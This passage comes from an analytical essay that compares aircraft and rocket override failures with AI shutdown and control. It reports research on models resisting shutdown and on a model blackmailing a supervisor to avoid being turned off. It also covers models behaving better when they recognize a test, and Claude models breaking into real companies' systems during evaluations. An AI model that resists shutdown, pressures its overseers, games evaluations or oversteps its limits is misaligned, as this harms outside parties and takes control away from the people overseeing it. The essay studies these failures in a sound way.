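Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows much about catastrophes. His main objection is that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it there, but drops it when told to. A request can similarly change what an agent prefers, either because the agent cares about doing what people ask or because an urgent request is a sign that something terrible will happen if it carries on. He also points out that an agent may have many goals and that a catastrophe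 would be bad for a lot of them, so staying on could serve one goal without serving all of them together.

This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the theorem alone proves the danger, but it depends on the agent caring at least somewhat about what people care about. If an optimizer's objective leaves people out, the only useful information in an urgent request to stop is that someone is about to press the button. Thorstad replies that there is a large gap between failing to do everything people want and caring so little that one causes a catastrophe after being warned. He is right that getting from the first to the second needs a separate argument, which evidence from a plane crash can't provide.

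### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

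Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once then has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If the human knows the action's true value, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −20. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is worth more than either acting or switching off, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, because acting and deferring are then both worth +10. If deferring takes any time, the robot does better to act immediately.

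The robot gains from letting a human switch it off only if the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, whatever the action, waiting for it would never be better than the robot's best choice on its own. The switch is valuable to the robot only as a source of information. No version of MCAS could have used that information, because the control law didn't estimate what anything was worth to the pilots.

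The obvious objection is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. (The Aeroflot autopilot came rather close to doing so.) Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth 6 − 14e, and the robot should stop deferring once e exceeds about 43%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate:

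| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | Acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts |

Bainbridge's argument makes this table more worrying. As a machine improves, it will tend to be more confident, so fewer human errors should be enough to make it stop deferring. Meanwhile, people who rarely need to step in get worse at it. The robot could therefore begin by deferring and later stop, even though its purpose hasn't changed and its reasoning is sound.

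That would be acceptable if the confidence were justified. Suppose the robot puts the probability at 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the human errs 5% of the time. By the robot's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −2 and deferring 5.3. An override is most valuable when the machine is confidently wrong, as a machine relying on a bent vane would be, but that is also when the robot has the least reason to defer.

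Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a gentler model of human error. The probability that the human allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is and e is the base of natural logarithms. With β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring to her is still worth about 3.4. In this model her mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. That suits someone choosing at leisure, but in the two 737 MAX cockpits the decisions with the highest stakes came amid a rattling control column and conflicting instruments, and there the relationship may well run the other way.

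Later researchers have relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, shows how to calculate the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, as the table shows. The practical advice is to avoid machine learning models that give a best estimate of people's preferences without a measure of its uncertainty.

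These results all assume that the robot is trying to serve the human, so they don't cover a misaligned optimizer. Suppose a machine scores +10 by its own measure for acting, whether or not the action harms people. If it defers to a person who blocks the harmful 40% of actions, its expected score falls to 6. It therefore has a reason to bypass the same well-informed human the first robot had a reason to wait for.

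### Language models and shutdown

Experiments with language models give some direct evidence about what AI systems do when someone tries to stop them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

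According to Thorstad's summary of the results, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. When they added that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they told it that this instruction took priority over all others, the rate dropped to 2%.

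The high rates in the basic version have an innocent explanation. The models were told to solve the problems and were not told to let the shutdown happen, so they may have treated it as an obstacle the user would want removed. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that complying only meant carrying on and asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one.

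A system with a strong drive to survive should resist replacement most, so compliance with replacement is good evidence that misunderstanding explains much of the effect. It is less clear that misunderstanding explains all of it. Palisade's researchers point out that some resistance continued after explicit instructions. They also found that models were less likely to comply when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Misunderstanding alone makes it hard to explain why models would comply less when the same instruction appears in a more authoritative place.

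Grok 4's 72% is the hardest figure to attribute to confusion, though a model can disobey because it weighs conflicting instructions badly rather than because it values its own survival. Thorstad notes that this was one model of thirteen, on one task, in which continuing did no significant harm. He thinks most of the results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That may be too generous to o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in the basic version until someone told them not to. Still, GPT-5 stopped resisting after a short instruction, and a system determined to stay on would not have.

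In a 2025 experiment published alongside Anthropic's Claude 4, the model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Like the robot's objection in Horstmann's experiment, the threat was directed at the person who controlled the override, which is the override's weakest part. But the story gave the model a threat of shutdown, a secret and a deadline, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible and gives little idea of how common it would be in ordinary use.

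These experiments are better evidence about resistance to correction than the MAX crashes, because the models' behavior changed depending on what they understood about the shutdown.

### Which override lessons carry over

The need for clear authority carries over from aircraft to AI. On the redesigned MAX, the pilots' trim input determines where the stabilizer returns, and no rule makes that input trigger another command. The shutdown experiments suggest that an AI developer has to settle in advance which instruction takes priority, who may give it, and what counts as obeying it. A model that has to work out mid-task whether its user prefers a finished job or a prompt shutdown will sometimes get it wrong. The Aeroflot flight shows that the people involved also have to know when control has changed hands.

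The lesson of limiting the automation's force also applies to AI, provided that the limit covers the total. The original MCAS limited each command to 2.5° but did not limit the total. An AI agent that can spend $1,000 per purchase without further approval has the same defect, since it can make fifty purchases. A limit on total spending is closer to Boeing's revised rule. However, MCAS could push the nose down only through the stabilizer, so one limit covered everything it could do. An optimizer that reaches its spending limit might persuade someone else to pay, so its designers have to limit that too.

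The cutout switches worked because no output of the flight computer could reconnect the motor. In Palisade's experiment, by contrast, the shutdown depended on a step that the model itself carried out. Cutting the power to a data centre from outside is closer to Boeing's design, but it works only while the system is confined to that data centre. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that confinement can fail. Also, a cutoff stops new commands but doesn't reverse old ones. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew disconnected MCAS and were left with a stabilizer they couldn't move by hand. An agent's payments and messages will likewise remain after someone switches it off, so its supervisors need a way to undo them.

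All of these measures assume that the system gains nothing by preventing an override, and that assumption doesn't carry over to misaligned AI. Engineers can test a cutout switch a thousand times and expect much the same results from the next thousand uses, because MCAS had no score to raise by staying connected. If an optimizer scores more by staying on, its search will favour actions that make the switch less likely to work. The test results then apply only to the actions that were available to it during testing.

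Some researchers are trying to restore the missing assumption by building agents that don't mind how long they run. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to postpone their shutdown. The training rewarded an agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, and for showing no preference between a short run and a long one. As Thorstad explains, they measured this neutrality by

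−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1 bit, when each has a probability of one half. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both counts.

A neutral agent still postpones its shutdown half the time in such a world. The hope is that an agent with no preference for a longer run won't go to any trouble to get one. The drawback is that a longer run is sometimes better for everybody. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 9, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 9, while a neutral one averages 5. The gap grows with the value of the extra time. The MAX has a similar drawback, because its new limit disables MCAS for the rest of a flight. That loss matters little to an airline, but it would matter more for the agents that companies most want to build, which are valuable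 because they keep working for a long time.

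## Assumptions about context, and what happens when they fail

When Boeing decided how reliable MCAS had to be on the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would use the trim and cutout switches in time to protect passengers. This was a context assumption, a condition that designers expect to hold whenever a system operates. Every design depends on such assumptions, and most are harmless. A thermostat's designer, for example, assumes that the thermometer is in the room the furnace heats.

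### Four assumptions about pilots

Before the FAA approves an airliner, the manufacturer identifies how each function could fail and classes each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be and what procedures and training crews need. According to the NTSB, Boeing classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. A failure in this class should be rare and may leave the crew with more work or less control.

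The classification depended on what pilots would do. The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

1. The crew will readily recognize an unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce any extra force on the controls, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
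4. Trained crews will follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. To check the hazard class, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier.

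Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading because it wanted to see how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever had caused it. But a false reading also sets off the stick shaker and several warnings, as it did on all three flights with a bad sensor, while in the simulator the moving stabilizer was the only thing wrong. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds in 2016, pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and its hazard classification did not change.

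Some invented numbers show how much the omission could matter. Suppose a sensor fails in this way on one flight in 100,000, and crews mishandle the resulting trim once in 10,000 times. MCAS would then cause one crash in a billion flights. If the alarms that come with a bad sensor raise the crews' failure rate to one in ten, MCAS would cause one crash in a million flights. For comparison, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, puts the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in 2.5 to 3 million flights, from all causes. Multiplying the two original rates underestimates the risk, as it did with the iced sensors, because the same fault triggers MCAS and makes the crew slower to stop it.

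There had been warnings about this kind of assumption. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study found no satisfactory way to estimate how often people would make mistakes with a particular design. In 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that, according to the French investigators, did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking what pilots will do.

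### Software from another rocket

Correct assumptions about a system's surroundings can also become false when designers move the system somewhere else. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly if they had to stop it in the last few seconds. They had needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant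 to change software that worked.

The alignment software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with an upper limit. An Ariane 4 could not reach that limit in its first 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after liftoff, the number went over the limit and the backup unit shut itself down. The active unit, running identical software, did the same a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

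Engineers had looked at this danger years earlier. They found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning held for Ariane 4, but the source code did not record it, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. An engineer who wanted to check the old assumption against the new rocket would have had trouble finding either the assumption or the trajectory.

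The shutdown rested on an assumption too, because the Ariane programme's engineers had planned for random hardware faults. If one unit has such a fault, it makes sense to stop it and switch to the spare, but a design error affects both. Unlike MCAS, the inertial unit also can't safely switch itself off, because the rocket can't fly without data on which way it is pointing. The Inquiry Board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate rather than shut down.

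A realistic test would have caught the error. The project had planned to include the real inertial units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software stand-ins instead. After the loss, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight. The Inquiry Board recommended that reviewers have a list of every restriction on how a piece of equipment can be used.

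MCAS has a partly similar history. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that Boeing designed it for high-speed turns and then modified it for a different situation at low speed, where it was much more aggressive. He asked whether poor communication was one reason that nobody dealt with the possible consequences. Unlike the Ariane engineers, who reused existing software in a different rocket, Boeing changed the software itself but left its hazard class the same.

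### Control beyond the cockpit

Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 missile-defence programs with John Knight, later developed a theory of accidents that fits both cases. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control, and counts laws, management and training as controls along with software. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the whole system within safe limits, which can happen even when every component works as specified. Each level of an organization, from the regulator down to the operator, needs an accurate picture of what it controls and enough feedback to keep that picture accurate.

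Ariane's inertial unit shut down as its specification required, so looking for a broken part would not have explained the failure. On Leveson's view, investigators should ask why the specification left out the rocket's trajectory and why no reviewer noticed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it, and that the FAA's oversight of it was fragmented.

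Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would react quickly. According to the committee, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this on to the FAA, so in Leveson's terms, the feedback existed but did not reach the people relying on the assumption.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is more sharply critical of the FAA than the Joint Authorities Technical Review was. The report argues that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed because an aircraft that met the rules crashed twice in five months. Two crashes from the same cause are harder to put down to bad luck than one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review supports a milder version of the argument, having found that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule on modified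 aircraft, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse every way the changes could interact with the rest of the aircraft. It recommended evaluating each change as part of a system that includes the flight and maintenance crews.

A weakness of Leveson's theory is that, after any accident, someone can find an inadequate control. The theory is more useful before an accident, as a guide to where assumptions may be going unchecked.

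Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that safety depends on how a system's technical parts interact with its users and the institutions around it, so a developer can't establish it by examining the model alone. Suppose a company tests a model that summarizes patients' records for doctors, who also read the full records. A hospital then starts using the summaries alone to decide who gets an urgent appointment. The model makes the same mistakes as before, but doctors no longer read the full records and catch them. On this view, the company should have said which use it tested, and it needs some way of learning that the use has changed.

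### The coin at the end of the level

Dobbe's advice applies whether the system follows a rule or pursues a goal. Goal misgeneralization, though, can happen only to a system that learned its goal in training. When it happens, the system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

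Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal over the other. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably.

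Counting coins alone would be misleading, because an agent heading right often runs into one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which the standard agent collected the coin about 59% of the time, only 3.6 points more than a baseline agent. That difference may have come from the standard agent getting killed or stuck less often.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and clearly distinguished it from a loss of competence. In the paper's main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, it learns to follow an expert that visits them in the correct order. If the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of competence. If they instead replace the expert with a guide that always goes in the wrong order, the agent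 skilfully follows the guide past every obstacle and keeps losing points, even though it can see its score falling.

The incompetent agent scores near zero, while the one following the wrong guide scores far below zero. The difference also affects what a designer should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that judges how good those results are. Better predictions usually fix incompetence, but if the judging component is biased, they make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

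Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. The agent's own growing skill had changed its environment, whereas the Ariane engineers had moved their software to a new one.

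Some of the examples are less convincing. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This fits their definition, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, but the behaviour looks more like a habit than a goal. CoinRun is a better example, because the agent had to find a new path to the right through each level.

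### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have checked more carefully whether a failure comes from a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied training methods meant to prevent the problem, and also measured how well each agent did at the suspected wrong goal, which the training had never rewarded. In a game about opening chests with keys, agents that scored badly still picked up plenty of keys. An agent that had lost its skills would have collected few keys as well.

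Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent in a strange environment behaves erratically, and whether it pursues whatever its most recent training rewarded. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 different pairs.

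To see whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and predicted that the agent would choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If object A scores one point more than B and two points more than C, an agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others, though training had not required consistent choices between them. Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second, and swapping the two stages could change an agent's final preferences. So a developer who wants to predict what a system will do in new conditions may need its whole training history. However, these agents were small networks in mazes, where an object's features are far easier to list than those of a working day.

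*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of the CoinRun problem. If two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere. The result doesn't establish how probable this is. The probability depends on the training method and on which goal is easier to learn.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in a language model. They first trained a small model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. The questions are identical apart from their labels. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning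 on only the questions labelled A.

In their simplified mathematical model, training changes each character's strength at the rate

w × (r − average reward),

where w is the character's current share of the answers and r is the reward it earns on the training questions. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 and Bob, who refuses, earns 0. With equal shares, the average is 0.3, so Alice's strength rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. How either character behaves on questions labelled B doesn't enter the formula at all.

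The real model behaved accordingly. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. In a version with years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026 and 2027, and training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would always have a model that underperformed on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this, and a model that refuses to answer isn't obviously pursuing any goal. But the experiment shows that a model can improve in training while getting worse elsewhere, even when the skill required is the same.

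### Systems that recognize a test

The labels in that experiment stand in for the difference between a test and ordinary use, which real models can pick up by themselves. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. These figures are based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would miss cases in which it recognized a test without mentioning it. Apollo and OpenAI also found evidence that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. By July 2026, Barzdukas and colleagues had written that there was extensive evidence that leading models can tell tests from real use.

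Every safety test assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the test. Engineers could have checked this assumption for Ariane's software by testing it with the trajectory the rocket would fly. If an AI model can recognize tests, whether the assumption holds also depends on which differences between the test and real use the model detects, and how it responds to them.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of certain situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 9.8%. If further training raises recognition to 20.6%, the measured rate will fall to 7.9%. The model will seem about a fifth safer, though its behaviour in use is unchanged. At 95% recognition, the measured rate will be 0.5%. The developer could correct for this if it knew the true share of recognized tests, but the model's written reasoning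 gives only a rough idea of that share.

Fixed rules can recognize tests as well. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes during them. But engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, and no line of code contains that ability. The model also needn't be planning to deceive anyone, since it may have learned only that certain kinds of task call for extra caution.

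### Evaluations that were not isolated

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during evaluations of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions said there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look. But a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the company running the tests knew.

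The three cases went differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and in four runs it got into the real company's systems. It carried on after concluding that the systems were probably real, though in two of the runs it decided the company must be a deliberate part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real machines. An internal research model also got into a real system but stopped once it worked out that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

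Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and said it had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This seems right about how the models reached the internet. They used a connection that people had left open, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of their test environment. Their instructions had also given most of Anthropic's models a false belief, much as a vane gave MCAS a false reading.

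But the false belief doesn't explain everything. MCAS had no way to discover that its reading was wrong, while these models found evidence against what they had been told and reasoned about it. The research model used that evidence to stop, which no fixed rule in this comparison could have done. Opus 4.7 had similar evidence and went on. It was pursuing the goal it had been given, so this is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization. But people presumably intended it to find the data without attacking anyone real. Inside a sealed simulation, pursuing the given goal could not have violated the intended one. When the simulation turned out not to be sealed, the model's skill made the mistake worse.

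The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it had the chance, because a run counts only if the model had a reason to leave the simulated network and found something outside it. Anthropic is also the main source for what its models believed, and it benefits from the milder description.

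### Writing assumptions down and testing them

In each of these cases, a fairly simple test would have exposed the assumption:

| System | Assumption | Did anyone record it? | Test that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Crews respond quickly and correctly | Yes, in the hazard assessment | A simulator session with a false sensor reading and all its alarms |
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal velocity stays below the software's limit | Not in the source code | The real software with Ariane 5's trajectory |
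| CoinRun agent | An agent that reaches the coin has learned to seek it | The researchers created it on purpose | A level with the coin somewhere else |
| Claude evaluations | The test machines can't reach the internet | Yes, in the instructions to the model | Trying to reach the internet from a test machine |

Writing an assumption down is therefore only a start. Boeing wrote its assumptions down, and the FAA endorsed them in its guidance. Anthropic wrote its assumption into the instructions, which did some harm because it gave the models a reason to think that whatever they found was simulated. Someone should also have the job of trying to make a written assumption fail, under conditions as bad as the real ones.

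This practice works well for AI when the assumption is about people, machines or networks, but it is harder to apply to what a model has learned. The CoinRun researchers knew which two goals they had made indistinguishable, so they knew to move the coin. The developer of a language model can vary the training tasks, and the CoinRun result with 2% of the levels suggests that even a little variety in the right place may help a lot. But the developer has no list of all the goals that would have earned the same reward. Even a good list would not be enough if the model behaved differently when it recognized a test.

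Monitoring a system in use partly avoids that last problem, because the system is doing the real work that the tests were meant to imitate, but it tends to find failures late. The earliest of the Claude incidents was in April 2026, and Anthropic began the review that found them on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incidents. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

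A capable model could also help by reporting when its surroundings don't match its instructions. The research model's decision to stop suggests that this is possible, and such a report might have exposed the open connection in April. But Opus 4.7 kept going even though it also suspected that it had reached a real company. Developers would still need to block the connection from outside the model and check the block before every run.
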